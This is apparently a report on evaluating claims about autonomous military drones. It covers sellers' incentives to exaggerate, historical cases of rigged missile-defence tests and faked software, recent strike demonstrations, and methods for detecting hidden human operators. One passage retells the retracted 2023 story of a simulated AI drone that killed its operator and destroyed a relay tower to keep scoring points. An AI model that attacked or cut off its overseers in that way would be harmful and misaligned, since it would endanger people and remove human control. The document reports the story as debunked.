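Companies need money, and they know things about their products that buyers don't. In the Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller notes that companies and individuals have strong incentives to oversell what future AI could do for armed forces, because this attracts investment. He adds that the American government has relatively little influence over such beliefs. A start-up may need new investors within months, while a buyer's operational test could be two years away. Its founders may believe they will make an exaggerated claim true by then.

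Competition for contracts pushes even honest companies to exaggerate. If a ministry compares brochures, a company that admits to a 60 percent hit rate loses to one that claims 90 percent. When a company sells abroad, its own government may also make claims for the product. Foreign buyers treat the home army's use of a drone as a recommendation, and officials who publish a bad test report may cause a domestic factory to lose orders.

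A company may exaggerate a drone's autonomy to buyers and understate it to export regulators. Buyers worried about jamming want a drone that needs no operator, while regulators may prefer one that an operator always controls. An evaluator should compare the two descriptions.

Buyers can make a company lose money on a product that doesn't work by paying only for successful tests. Suppose each drone costs $30,000 to build, and the ministry pays $50,000 for each one that hits its target in the ministry's own trial and nothing for a miss. A company whose drones hit 90% of the time earns an average of $15,000 per drone. A company whose drones hit 40% of the time loses an average of $10,000 per drone, so it has good reason not to bid. Bidding on these terms meets Fearon's condition for an informative signal, provided that the company cannot influence the trial.

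### Whether hidden AI can deter

Deterrence depends on what the adversary believes, so a capability that nobody can demonstrate seems useless as a deterrent. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, argues that AI's opacity and the incentives for secrecy make it especially hard for states to send signals by revealing or brandishing AI capabilities. Autonomy might make a threat more credible if the adversary believes the autonomy is real, but it also makes reassurance harder because the adversary may doubt that anyone can call off the attack. Lonergan does not expect AI to have a single effect on deterrence and offers these points as propositions for others to test.

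CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined in 2023 how governments and companies could use costly signals in AI. It lists four kinds:

- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment that is embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models.
- **Sunk costs** are paid at the start, as with large investments in test facilities.
- **Installment costs** fall due later, for example through continuing verification.
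- **Reducible costs** are paid up front, but the sender can offset them over time, as with investment in more interpretable models.

These signals mostly reveal intentions. A government's promise to test its drones does not show that they can find a tank. Test facilities come closest to evidence of capability, since a state with no serious programme has little use for them. CSET also advises policymakers to consider whether, how and through which channel to reveal a capability. For instance, a closed demonstration for a rival's generals might convince them without giving every other army the same information.

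The case for deterrence by AI is strongest when rivals can see the results. A rival that has watched 500 drones hit their targets has reason to fear them whether software or people aimed them. But the difference matters a great deal when the rival chooses its defences.

### The costs of the two errors

Jamming is an important defence against small drones, and RAND's *For Geopolitics, What AI Can't Do Will Be as Important as What It Can* (2025) describes drones that recognise targets on their own as the logical answer to it. An army that misjudges whether its enemy has such drones may give up jammers that would have worked, or rely on jammers that fail on the first day of fighting.

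Believing a false claim can also start an arms race, as the imagined bomber gap nearly did when the US Air Force used it to ask for more B-52s. It can even cause the war that the exaggeration was meant to prevent. The Perry World House collection notes, in its editors' discussion of Mueller's chapter, that fear of a disarming AI-enabled strike could motivate a preventive attack even if such a strike is technically impossible. Claimants may also fool themselves. RAND warns that an army with a new autonomous capability could become overconfident and overextended. Underestimating a rival's strength can also lead to war, as it did for Russia against Japan in 1904.

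Officials have to choose between these risks with poor information. In *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), retired general Jack Shanahan describes decision-makers torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it cannot add four-digit numbers. The paper proposes that AI developers help governments reduce this uncertainty. Developers have the technical knowledge, but Pruet and colleagues wrote for OpenAI, and a government that accepts such help is relying partly on companies that sell AI.

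A bluff can cost a rival government money even when the rival doubts it, because preparing for a claim can be worthwhile even if the claim is probably false. If C is the money wasted by preparing for a false claim, and L is the extra loss from not preparing for a true one, preparing is the better choice when the probability that the claim is true is above C ÷ (C + L). With C at $1 billion and L at $9 billion, the threshold is 10 percent. The evaluator in the earlier example started at 30 percent and reached 33 percent after a successful public demonstration, so the government should prepare in either case.

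The strict test could change the decision. Of 300 real systems, 30 would fail it, and of 700 fakes, 665 would. A failure therefore lowers the probability that the system is real to about 4 percent, and the government can avoid spending its billion. Without such a test, it can still start with defences that are useful whether or not the system is real. Netting over vehicles, for example, can stop a piloted drone as well as an autonomous one.

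## Past cases of rigged tests and faked software

Actual cases are harder to classify as real or staged than the arithmetic so far suggests. In the oldest case here, a single programme first planned to fake a success and then achieved a real one.

### The Homing Overlay Experiment

In the early 1980s the US Army tried to show that an interceptor could destroy an incoming nuclear warhead by flying straight into it. Earlier interceptors carried nuclear explosives because they were not accurate enough to work without them. The Eagle's *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), an article by the history office of the Army's missile defence command, describes the method. A missile carrying a mock warhead took off from California towards Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, and the interceptor took off from Kwajalein about 20 minutes later. Above the atmosphere, the interceptor's computers used an infrared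 sensor to find the objects ahead, identify the warhead and steer towards it. Just before impact the interceptor was to open a 13-foot net of spokes. The Army flew four tests, starting in 1983. The first three interceptors missed, and the fourth hit its target on 10 June 1984.

The Pentagon had also prepared to fake a hit, as the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, established ten years later. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) reports that the plan was to make near misses look like hits and so change what the Soviet Union believed about American missile defences. According to Stars and Stripes' *Star wars tests allegedly rigged to deceive soviets* (1994), officials loaded the target with bombs connected to sensors, so that a distant observer would see an explosion at about the right moment even if the interceptor missed. This could only work if the interceptor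 came close, and the early ones missed by too much. The plan was in place for the first two flights, and the Pentagon dropped it before the third.

Washington presented the fourth flight as the first proof that President Reagan's missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative or "Star Wars", was feasible. Congress later spent about $30 billion on the programme. The effect on Moscow is much less certain. Former officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says* credited the wider deception with persuading the Soviets to spend tens of billions of dollars on countermeasures, but they spoke anonymously, and the deception's success reflected well on them. The bombs never produced a convincing false hit, so any alarm the June 1984 flight caused was a response to a real collision.

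In August 1993, four unnamed former officials told the New York Times that the fourth test was rigged. In *Reagan's great lie in the sky*, Usborne (1993) repeats their account that radio beacons guided the two missiles together. One of the four, a Pentagon scientist, said that after three failures another miss would have cost the programme hundreds of millions of dollars. Caspar Weinberger, defence secretary at the time of the test, called the idea of a deception programme "quite absurd". The civilian test director admitted there were beacons but said they only helped ground crews track the missiles for safety.

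GAO found that there had been a deception programme, contrary to what Weinberger had said, and that the Pentagon had never told Congress about it. But it also found that the officials were wrong about the fourth flight. The interceptor's own infrared sensor had guided it, and the collision, not an explosive charge, had destroyed the target. The Eagle quotes the investigators as saying that the interceptor carried no receiver for the beacon's signal. Some of the deception hardware was still on board the target in later flights, but it did not interfere with the interceptor.

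The auditors did find that the Army had enhanced the target's infrared visibility because it was unsure how well the sensor would perform. GAO considered this reasonable and concluded that the Army and the Pentagon had not misrepresented the test, although neither had told Congress about the enhancement. Senator David Pryor, who had asked for the investigation, remained convinced that the enhancements were part of a pattern of deception.

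Using a brighter target is fair in an early experiment if the people who read the results know about it. The flight proved that an interceptor could find and hit a warhead of that brightness, but not that the same sensor would have found a dimmer one, and a member of Congress had no way to notice the difference. The Army's own history article mentions neither the deception plan nor the enhancement.

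### TRW's software for telling warheads from decoys

In space a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so an interceptor has to tell them apart by small differences in the heat they give off. In the 1990s Boeing was developing a sensor for this purpose, and its subcontractor TRW was writing the software to pick out the warhead. In June 1997 a rocket carried the sensor past a mock warhead and several decoys, without trying to hit anything. The companies reported that the software had told the warhead from the decoys.

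GAO's auditors published two reports on this flight on the same day, both titled *Missile Defense* (2002). One examines the allegations of a former TRW engineer, and the other examines those of a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Together they give an unusually full account of the facts behind a one-line claim of success.

During the flight, the sensor recorded infrared signals for some tens of seconds and sent them to the ground, but the software did not choose a target. Boeing processed the signals and passed them to TRW, whose program extracted features from each object's signal, compared them with reference data supplied beforehand (the features expected from each object) and ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead. Boeing's automatic tracking tools were not ready, so one of its engineers tracked the objects through the data by hand. GAO's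 outside experts found that the sensor often registered electrical noise as targets, and large numbers of false alarms could have overwhelmed an automatic tracker.

The companies disclosed these limits in stages.

| Date | What Boeing and TRW put in writing |
| --- | --- |
| 13 August 1997 | The sensor detected the targets, and the software told the mock warhead from the decoys |
| 22 August 1997 | The sensor's performance was "excellent"; the body of the report also mentions noise, poor cooling, false alarms and lost data |
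| 11 December 1997 | The sensor detected objects less reliably than expected, its calibration was inconsistent, and the software sharply raised one object's rank near the end |
| 1 April 1998 | The successful result came from a selected part of the flight, with reference data cut to match |

TRW selected about one-third of the signals. Most of what it left out came from early in the flight, when the sensor's temperature was fluctuating and the signals kept breaking off. TRW also left out the final seconds, which is harder to explain. The former employee alleged that TRW dropped them because the software was picking a decoy by then. A review team said that TRW had stopped when objects began to leave the sensor's view, but GAO found that the gap started several seconds earlier. Boeing said that the images were blurred, but GAO could not confirm this for all the missing data. When TRW later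 analysed a few more seconds, a decoy rose in the ranking, although the warhead stayed on top. GAO could not tell what the remaining seconds would have shown.

Choosing which data to analyse can make chance look like skill. A program that guesses blindly among ten objects has a 10 percent chance of naming the warhead from any one stretch of data. If its makers try seven independent stretches and report the best, the chance that at least one gives the right answer is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 percent. Neighbouring seconds of one flight are far from independent, and nobody has shown that TRW picked its stretch this way, but the example explains why a reviewer would want the whole recording.

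Neither of the two technical reviews before GAO's used the whole recording. Nichols Research, a contractor that helped the government oversee the work, read TRW's code line by line and ran it in 48 simulated attacks, and the software met Boeing's requirement in 45. But Nichols had supplied it with perfect information about how each object would look, and the simulated decoys were simpler than the ones flown in 1997. Nichols had planned to run the software on the flight data but did not, citing limited resources. Its engineers told GAO that this would have taken two weeks once they had all the information they needed.

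The Phase One Engineering Team, a group of scientists from federally funded research centres, had two months to carry out the second review. It wrote its own version of the software's main functions and got essentially the same result as TRW. But it used the same third of the signals, already processed by Boeing and TRW, and built its reference data from TRW's simulations. The matching result therefore shows mainly that TRW's calculations were correct. The team called the software well designed but fragile, because it was unlikely to work well if the objects did not look as expected. GAO concluded that neither review had proved or disproved TRW's claim, and stated in a companion report that nobody had independently verified it.

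The officials closest to the project may never have been deceived. They told GAO that the contractors had described all the problems to them orally in late August 1997, but neither side could produce a record of this. The deputy manager of the project office said that the office did not tell others in the Pentagon about the problems. Readers further from the project had a report whose summary called the sensor's performance excellent. The Department of Justice relied mainly on the two technical reviews when it decided, in March 1999, not to join the former employee's lawsuit.

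That employee, Nira Schwartz, had started the dispute more than a year before the flight. In February 1996 she told TRW that a planned addition to the software could not extract the features it needed, and demanded that the company inform the Pentagon. TRW fired her in March. In April she sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue over fraud on the government's behalf and share any money recovered. She later added allegations about the flight test. The April 1998 disclosure of the one-third figure was partly a reply to questions from the criminal investigators assigned to her case, so the figure might never have been written down without her.

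Theodore Postol, an MIT professor, learned of her claims, did his own analysis and wrote to the White House in May 2000. He alleged that the simplest decoys could defeat the system and that the contractors and the programme office had tampered with data to hide this. *Cooling Failure Issues* (2002), a set of slides presenting his case, marks two stretches of flight data as removed without explanation. Postol also alleged that officials hid the weakness by flying fewer decoys in later tests. Those officials told GAO that an independent panel had advised them to keep early tests simple because hitting a warhead was already hard enough. They settled on one decoy, a large balloon. Whatever their reasons, hits in such tests are little evidence of whether the software could handle many decoys.

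The audit was then itself disputed. In a letter to Congress, Ghoshroy (2005), the lead technical analyst on GAO's team, charged that the agency had shielded the contractors. Congressman Howard Berman had asked whether TRW or others falsified or covered up test data, but the published report instead addressed whether they disclosed the key results and limitations. Ghoshroy also argued that the oral briefing of August 1997 probably never took place. GAO replied that all the other technical and programme staff on the review disagreed with him, and its head, David Walker, called him a "relatively low-level, disgruntled employee" (UPI, *GAO accused of coverup*, 2006).

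Walker himself had written to Berman that the assessment focused on disclosure, so there is little doubt that the question changed. A contractor can disclose every flaw in a test and still have made a false claim, so GAO's answer does not settle the fraud allegation. TRW nevertheless said the report showed it had "acted properly", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted*. A later Pentagon inquiry, described in MIT News' *Department of Defense report finds no basis for research misconduct charges*, found the allegations against two members of the review team unsubstantiated. That finding clears the reviewers of misconduct, but the test on the full data is still missing.

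### Dennis Montgomery and eTreppid

The TRW dispute concerned real software and a real flight, but in the Dennis Montgomery case, investigators have never been able to examine working software.

Montgomery, a programmer, and Warren Trepp, a former bond trader, founded eTreppid Technologies in Nevada in 1998. The company started with video compression. Montgomery then said his software could recognise weapons, vehicles and faces in video from Predator drones. In 2003 he told American intelligence officials that he could read messages al-Qaeda had hidden in broadcasts by Al Jazeera, the Qatari television network. In a 2011 New York Times investigation, James Risen and Eric Lichtblau reported that Montgomery and his associates received more than $20 million in government contracts.

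Colleagues later told the FBI that Montgomery had repeatedly doctored demonstrations for visiting officials. Risen's book *Pay Any Price* (2014) describes one, drawing on court documents. Montgomery stood in a field with a toy bazooka while military officers watched a screen indoors. He secretly used a mobile phone to signal an employee in another room, who pressed a key to make a picture of a bazooka appear on the officers' screen. If the account is accurate, this was a very simple Wizard of Oz demonstration, in which the hidden person did not need to see the target.

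Officials who believed in the Al Jazeera messages acted on them. Montgomery's output was letters and numbers, some of which analysts read as flight numbers. On 21 December 2003 the American government raised its terrorism alert level, and over the following days airlines cancelled several flights to the United States, including Air France services between Paris and Los Angeles. Risen and Lichtblau report that President Bush also ordered airliners over the Atlantic to turn back.

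French officials wanted to know why their aircraft had been grounded, so they commissioned a technology company to examine the Al Jazeera broadcasts. Its engineers concluded that the pictures had too few pixels to hold the bar codes that Montgomery said he was reading. They did not need his cooperation or his software, because anyone could record the broadcasts, and the fixed number of pixels in a television picture limits how much can be hidden in it. They could refute the claim this way only because Montgomery had said exactly where the messages were.

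CIA officials came to believe that Montgomery's technology was fake, but apparently nobody told the military's Special Operations Command, which was also paying for it. In 2009 the Air Force approved a further $3 million contract for the technology, even though a contracting officer knew that other agencies were sceptical.

What is established and what is alleged need separating here, because much of the evidence comes from people with an interest in the outcome.

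- **Established:** the contracts, the raised alert and the cancelled flights. Montgomery and Trepp also fell out in 2006 and went to court over who owned the software.
- **Reported, mainly by unnamed former officials:** the link between Montgomery's output and the cancelled flights, and the contents of the French study, which has never been published.
- **Alleged:** the staged demonstrations. The accounts come from colleagues on the other side of the ownership dispute, and Montgomery denies that the technology was a hoax.

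Montgomery sued Risen for defamation over the book, and in 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of his case. Montgomery had to prove that the statements about his software were false, but he had not produced the software or other evidence that it worked. The court did not find that he had committed fraud, but his failure to produce the software counts against him because he had an obvious reason to show it if it worked.

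### Nate

Khlaaf and Myers West cited the shopping app Nate as evidence that companies hide human labour behind AI. The app has no military use, but prosecutors have described in detail how a company can routinely hide such labour for several years.

Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, told investors that its AI could complete purchases on any online shop and needed people only for unusual cases. Investors put more than $40 million into the company. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud. They allege that the automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines entered the purchases by hand. They also allege that he told staff to keep this secret and restricted access to the company's automation figures. The indictment gives only the prosecution's side.

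The customers received the shoes or shirts they had ordered, so they had little reason to ask who had filled in the form. An investor could find out how many purchases people typed in by hand only from the internal figures or the workers. The technology news site The Information reported in 2022, almost three years before the charges, that people had handled between 60 and 100 percent of transactions during 2021. That range may differ from the prosecutors' figure partly because the two sides counted simple scripts differently, since a script can fill in a form without any AI.

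### The rogue drone that nobody tested

False beliefs about military AI can also spread when nobody is trying to fake anything. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a conference of the Royal Aeronautical Society in London. The society's published summary described a simulated test in which an AI drone earned points for destroying missile sites, and a human operator could forbid an attack. In this account, the drone killed the operator for getting in its way. After its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communication tower that relayed the operator's orders.

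News organisations around the world repeated the story. The Air Force denied that it had run any such simulation, and Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment. The correction took about a day once reporters asked the Air Force. The original reports gave no date, place, software or number of runs for the supposed simulation, and any of these omissions was a reason to ask earlier. The denial came from an interested party, but Hamilton could not cite a test, and nobody has since produced evidence of one.

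### How the cases came to light

| Case | First public challenge | What exposed it | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Homing Overlay | 1993, nine years after the last flight | Former officials, then an audit of the records | How much the brighter target helped |
| TRW | 2000, three years after the flight | A dismissed engineer's lawsuit, then study of the flight data | What the software would do with the full recording |
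| Montgomery | Around 2010, six years after the flights stopped | An outside technical check, then a dispute between business partners | Whether any working software existed |
| Nate | 2022, about four years after the company began | Journalists, then prosecutors | The charges, unless a court has found them proved |
| Rogue drone | Within days | Questions to the Air Force | Little |

Insiders were important in the first three cases because they knew what visitors had not seen, but they were less reliable on the details. The officials who spoke in 1993 were right that a deception programme existed but wrong about the most important test. An evaluator should treat an insider's account as a reason to request specific records that could prove it wrong. In 1993 the useful question was whether the interceptor carried a receiver. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hasty Judgment on Star Wars Test*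 reports that former officials raised this question within weeks, long before the auditors answered it.

Technical checks gave the clearest answers when the checker had data that the claimant had not selected. The French engineers had the broadcasts, and GAO had the records of the 1984 flight. The review team in the TRW case was at least as expert, but its expertise could not make up for working with data that the contractors had already cut and processed. Access to raw data is therefore often decisive for an evaluator, and it may cost less than another panel of specialists.

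Lawsuits force people to produce documents and testify under oath, but when the subject is a weapon, the government can prevent this. In the Montgomery litigation, the Justice Department obtained protective orders that kept details of the technology out of court. The state secrets privilege also lets the government withhold evidence on grounds of national security. *Congressman Berman and Senator Grassley Warn Ashcroft Against Misuse of State Secrets* (2003), from Berman's office, shows the two lawmakers' concern that the privilege would be misused in a suit by Schwartz. In *Schwartz v. Raytheon Co* (2005), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a separate suit she brought against Raytheon, because the government had decided that the case threatened its interest in protecting military information. Secrecy may be justified in each case, but it makes the courts a weaker check on claims about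 weapons than on claims about consumer apps.

Knowledge of a problem also did not reach the people who needed it. The TRW project office did not pass on what it said it had heard, and the CIA apparently did not warn Special Operations Command. Before arranging a new trial, a government evaluator should ask which other agencies have already looked at the product.

These cases don't show how common deception is. They are known because somebody talked, sued or obtained the data, and a fraud in which none of that happened would be missing from the table. Four exposed frauds would imply about eight in total if half of all frauds come to light, but about 200 if only one in fifty does. Calculating a rate would also require the number of honest claims made over the same years. Exposure can take years, so the rigging of a 2024 demonstration might not become public until the 2030s. All the cases come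 from the United States, which has congressional auditors, whistleblower laws and a press that can publish leaks. The absence of Russian or Chinese cases from the table is therefore not evidence of how honest Russian or Chinese claims are.

Checking every test in a programme, whether or not anyone has complained, gives better evidence. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* did this for seven early flight tests of missile interceptors. The programme had counted five as successes and two as failures, and GAO concluded that it had inaccurately described some results of four of the seven. That is 57 percent, but the sample is so small that a standard 95 percent interval would run from about 18 to 90 percent, if the seven were a random sample. An inaccurate description also falls far short of a deliberate fake. In one of the four tests, the Army was wrong to say that the flight had shown a protective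 shroud to be effective but right about the cooling system on the same vehicle. If that pattern is typical, evaluators will find far more overstated results than hidden human operators.

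## Public demonstrations and how to rule out a hidden operator

In the earlier calculation, a successful public demonstration raised belief in a claim by only three points. The details of a demonstration are still worth reading closely, because companies often disclose what people did during the test even when the headlines omit it.

### The Swedish strike test

In January 2026 a small drone flew over a snow-covered test range at Karlskoga, Sweden, found several objects and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive. The drone was a loitering munition, a weapon that searches an area from the air before it attacks. It was part of the Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition (ALMA) programme of BAE Systems Bofors, an arms maker. Scaleout Systems, a company in Uppsala, supplied the AI.

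People had a larger role than the phrase "picked its own target" suggests. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* reports that they drew the map the drone relied on, set the limits of the mission and pressed a button to start it. A pilot stood by but did not intervene, and a data link stayed open throughout. The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*.

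Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes the software's steps. A model on the drone labels the objects in each camera frame. The program compares each vehicle's size in the image with the known size of that type of vehicle to estimate its distance, then calculates its position. A weighted formula scores the objects, and the drone heads for the one with the highest score. If it loses sight of that target, it flies to the target's last known position and keeps looking.

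People can set the ranking criteria for each mission. If they ranked armoured engineering vehicles highest and the range held only one, they had in effect decided the result before take-off, provided the drone recognised the vehicle. With two such vehicles, the software would have had to choose between them. Neither news report gives the weights in the formula or the number of vehicles of each type.

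The accounts also differ on the data link. The Tom's Hardware headline describes the drone as working with "zero external comms", while TechRadar reports a continuous connection. Both may be based on the fact that the software did not need the link, but that does not mean the drone flew without one. Nobody reports cutting the link during the strike.

It is unclear how many flights there were. Tom's Hardware treats the flight in Scaleout's article as a separate demonstration, with a different airframe, the Airolit S1. Scaleout's article lists a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle as target types, but no engineering vehicle. However, it describes a strike demonstration in the same town in the same winter, and Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* places the ALMA demonstration at BAE's Winter Demo 2026. So an outsider can't be sure that the performance figures in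 the article, such as locating targets to within one or two metres, come from the flight that dropped the explosive.

BAE's release about the event does not mention the strike, as TechRadar noted, but the company may have preferred to publicise the twenty or so firms that attended. Much of the detail in the coverage seems to come from Scaleout and its video, so further articles add little independent evidence. The test is reasonable evidence that a drone with this software can reach a vehicle on a snowy range. The claim that no human helped rests mainly on Scaleout's word, and the success rate cannot be estimated because the accounts do not give the number of attempts.

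### Demonstrations in the United States

Scout AI, a Californian start-up, blew up an unarmed truck in a test that began with a typed command. In *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, Jacobs describes how a model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and passed tasks to models a tenth that size on a ground vehicle and its drones. The vehicle drove to a waypoint and released the drones, and one of them hit the truck, without human intervention in real time. Jacobs does not give the wording of the command. If the command named the truck or its location, a person had chosen the target before the vehicle set out.

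Jamming might also affect this system more than the Swedish one, because the planning model probably ran on a larger computer and communicated with the vehicles through a data link. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model would need about 50 gigabytes of memory. Scout AI says its film was shot "during live operations", which could suggest combat, but Jacobs calls the event a closed military test.

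Auterion, a drone software company, let a reporter watch a more modest demonstration on a farm in Maryland. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian translation of the news agency's report, describes the operator zooming in on a working Cold War British tank, selecting five patches of pixels on it and pressing a button. Five quadcopters flew the last 200 metres on their own and struck the side of the tank one after another with chalk charges. A person had chosen the tank and every aim point, so this is close to the invented drone whose operator marks a vehicle on a screen. RTVI, a Russian-language news outlet that summarised the same report, cites Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, as saying that a person currently has to confirm any target the AI selects.

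Accounts of an earlier Auterion test differ on the military's role. Auterion (2026) announced that one operator had directed three armed drones against three targets at Camp Blanding, a military range in Florida. The operator assigned the objectives and authorised the strikes, and software handled the flying. According to Auterion's page, members of the armed services "observed" the operation. According to the version on Autonomy Global's *Swarm Forge Program* (2026), they "conducted" it, which would make it much more like an operational test. Auterion also stressed that the warheads could defeat heavy armour, but RTVI reports that an earlier test at a Florida National Guard base, apparently this one, used inflatable model tanks as targets.

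The US Navy has tested autonomous drones against simulated opponents. Taylor (2026), in *AI-enabled autonomy demonstration conducted by U.S. Navy for Collaborative Combat Aircraft effort*, reports that on 11 December 2025 two real target drones flew off California under Hivemind, Shield AI's autonomy software. They exchanged data with a virtual F/A-18 fighter and two simulated enemy aircraft. A simulated enemy gives off no heat and returns no radar echo, so the drones' own sensors could not have found it. The same limit applies to a missile launch from the YFQ-44A, Anduril's uncrewed jet. *US Air Force Tests AI-Enabled Drone in Live Missile Launch* (OECD, 2026), a machine-written summary, reports that the jet located a "digital threat" by itself and fired a real missile under human supervision.

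Before the YFQ-44A first flew, Anduril promised that the jet would be semi-autonomous from take-off. "There is no stick and throttle," an executive said in *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy* (Losey, 2025), adding that the jet would follow a preplanned flight while people on the ground oversaw it. Anduril's competitor, General Atomics, used remote pilots for its jet's first flight, as it does for all new aircraft, because this reduces risk and yields better data. A remote pilot on a first flight is therefore poor evidence that a company's autonomy software is weak.

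| Demonstration | What it supports | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swedish strike test | A drone reached a vehicle on a snowy range | Whether software alone chose the vehicle; flight without a link |
| Scout AI, California | Vehicles carried out a typed order and hit a truck | Whether a person named the truck; performance under jamming |
| Auterion, Maryland | Five drones steered themselves to points that a person had marked | Whether they could find a tank unaided |
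| Auterion, Florida | One person directed three armed drones at once | Results against real armour; use by ordinary soldiers |
| US Navy, California | Software flew two real drones in a partly simulated exercise | Whether sensors on board could find a real opponent |
| Anduril, first flight | If it went as promised, the jet flew a planned route without a remote pilot | Decisions that depart from the plan |

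None of these demonstrations supports a success rate.

### Reading pictures and parades

Pictures are good evidence about hardware. Army Recognition's *Auterion's AI swarm drone strike test signals the future battlefield* used Auterion's footage of a 2025 test to identify at least two quadcopters at very low altitude, the shape of their payloads, and an inflatable tank as the target. None of these details shows whether a person or software selected the tank. Felstead (2026), in *MQ-28 Ghost Bat makes first air-to-ground strike using SDB-I*, reproduces a Boeing picture of a bomb leaving an uncrewed jet, with a caption that presents the release as further validation of the jet's autonomy. The picture would look the same if the strike had relied on a remote pilot or a stored coordinate.

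An evaluator with only a video can at least check whether it shows a single event. Shadows turn by about 15 degrees an hour on average, so during a 320-second mission they should move by little more than one degree. A larger jump between clips means the editor joined footage from different flights or times of day. An unbroken shot that includes the operator's hands and screen is better evidence, although it can't exclude a second operator elsewhere.

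The company usually has much better records than the film it publishes. Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* describes how Scout AI stores its engineers' spoken notes from field tests, synchronised with the video and the telemetry. Since such a file already exists, a company can hardly tell an evaluator who asks for it that providing it would be too much work.

Parades offer less evidence than a good video. In Beijing on 3 September 2025, trucks carried several new uncrewed combat aircraft past the reviewing stand. Foreign analysts could compare the aircraft's shapes and sizes, but some cautioned that the aircraft might be mock-ups.

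In March 2025, North Korea's state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un at a test of attack drones that it said used new AI technology. State media also showed a new radar aircraft, which a South Korean military spokesman said looked heavy and would probably be easy to shoot down. Analysts can make that kind of judgement from an aircraft's outline, but they could not tell from the pictures of the drones hitting their targets whether AI had guided them.

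### Freezing the software and drawing the scenario

Ruling out a hidden operator starts before the flight. The evaluator should take a complete copy of the software and only then choose the scenario, because a company that knows where the vehicles will stand while it can still change the software can store their positions. Both sides calculate a hash of the copy, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. According to Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI* (2026), the company already records such a hash for every version of its models.

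Hashing the model alone would not detect changes to the map, the scoring weights or any stored coordinates, which may be in other files, so the frozen copy has to include those too. The company might also replace the software in flight. The detection model that Scaleout uses most is about 10.7 megabytes, according to its maker, Ultralytics. A one-megabit-per-second link could deliver a new copy in about 86 seconds, well within the 200-second search in Sweden. Battle Updates, a defence news site, reports that a General Atomics test jet switched between two companies' AI pilots while airborne. The evaluator should compare hashes before and after each flight and block updates in between. A signed record of which program was running would be even better.

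Once the software is frozen, the evaluator draws lots to choose the scenario. Three different vehicles can be placed on twelve spots in 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 ways, and a drone with one stored position would find the right vehicle there by luck one time in twelve. A company could improve those odds by programming the drone to visit all twelve spots, or by having an employee watch the vehicles arrive and radio their positions. To prevent this, the evaluator can keep the spots secret, keep the company's staff where they can't see the vehicles, and move some vehicles after launch.

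### Radio links, cables and stored routes

Receivers around the range can record the time and direction of every transmission they pick up. A person who steers by the drone's camera needs a steady stream of video from the drone and has to send commands back. Even if the company encrypts both, the commands should come just before the drone turns, and an evaluator can look for that pattern.

Choosing a target remotely takes far less radio traffic than steering the drone. An operator needs to send only three bits to pick one vehicle out of eight, and a company could hide them in routine status messages. An emission record with no suspicious transmissions is therefore good evidence against remote steering but weak evidence against remote target selection. The evaluator can rule out remote target selection by repeating the flight with no receiver on the drone.

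Quwa's *Nordic Air Defence Demonstrates Radio-Silent K100XR Drone Interceptor* reports a claim that suits this method. The Swedish company showed journalists an interceptor that it describes as radio-silent, with an optional data link. A single transmission from the interceptor would disprove that claim. But a drone that transmits nothing could still receive commands from someone watching on the ground, so the recorders would also have to cover ground transmitters.

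Jamming is a more direct test than recording if it covers every link. Battle Updates describes a 25-kilogram drone that flew with an ordinary radio link, a mobile phone connection and a satellite connection at once, so jamming any one of them would have left two. A drone can also trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming does not affect. The spool adds weight and the cable may remain on the ground, so inspectors should open the casing before the flight and walk the route afterwards. Removing the receivers is usually simpler than jamming every band, and it does not disrupt other people's radios.

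A room with metal walls blocks radio signals too, but a drone that searches several kilometres of countryside can't fly its mission there. Instead, the evaluator can put the drone's computer in the room, feed it camera footage and record the steering commands it produces. The company might have tuned the software to familiar footage, so the evaluator should film new material.

A drone that fails after losing its link may have been relying on a computer on the ground rather than a human pilot. Carnegie Mellon University, for example, has demonstrated autonomous missions in which a ground computer supports several drones. To check for a hidden pilot, the evaluator can lock the ground computer in an empty room, leave it connected only to the drones and repeat the flight. If the drones then succeed, the company did not need a hidden operator, but any claim that all the processing happens on board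 is false.

According to Tom's Hardware, Scaleout ran its own link-cut test in an air force demonstration, which the company described in June 2026. Scaleout degraded and then cut the connection to a computer in Uppsala. The computer kept detecting objects at the full frame rate and sent its stored results when the connection returned. This supports the claim that the detection software can work offline. But the computer was in a laboratory and Scaleout cut the connection itself, so the test is weak evidence about whether anyone helped the drone in January.

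None of these radio checks can detect a stored route. Blocking satellite navigation would make such a route harder to follow, but it might also disable a genuinely autonomous drone. Scaleout lists GPS drift among its sources of error, so its drone apparently uses satellite navigation. Moving the target vehicle after launch is a fairer test, since a drone with a stored route will fly to the old spot. A company could pass this test with a simple homing program that attacks whatever vehicle is nearest. If the evaluator leaves a less valuable vehicle at the old spot, a drone running that program will hit the wrong one.

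An evaluator can also look for mistakes that only the software would make. Scaleout's program calculates distance roughly as

distance = focal length × real height ÷ height in the image.

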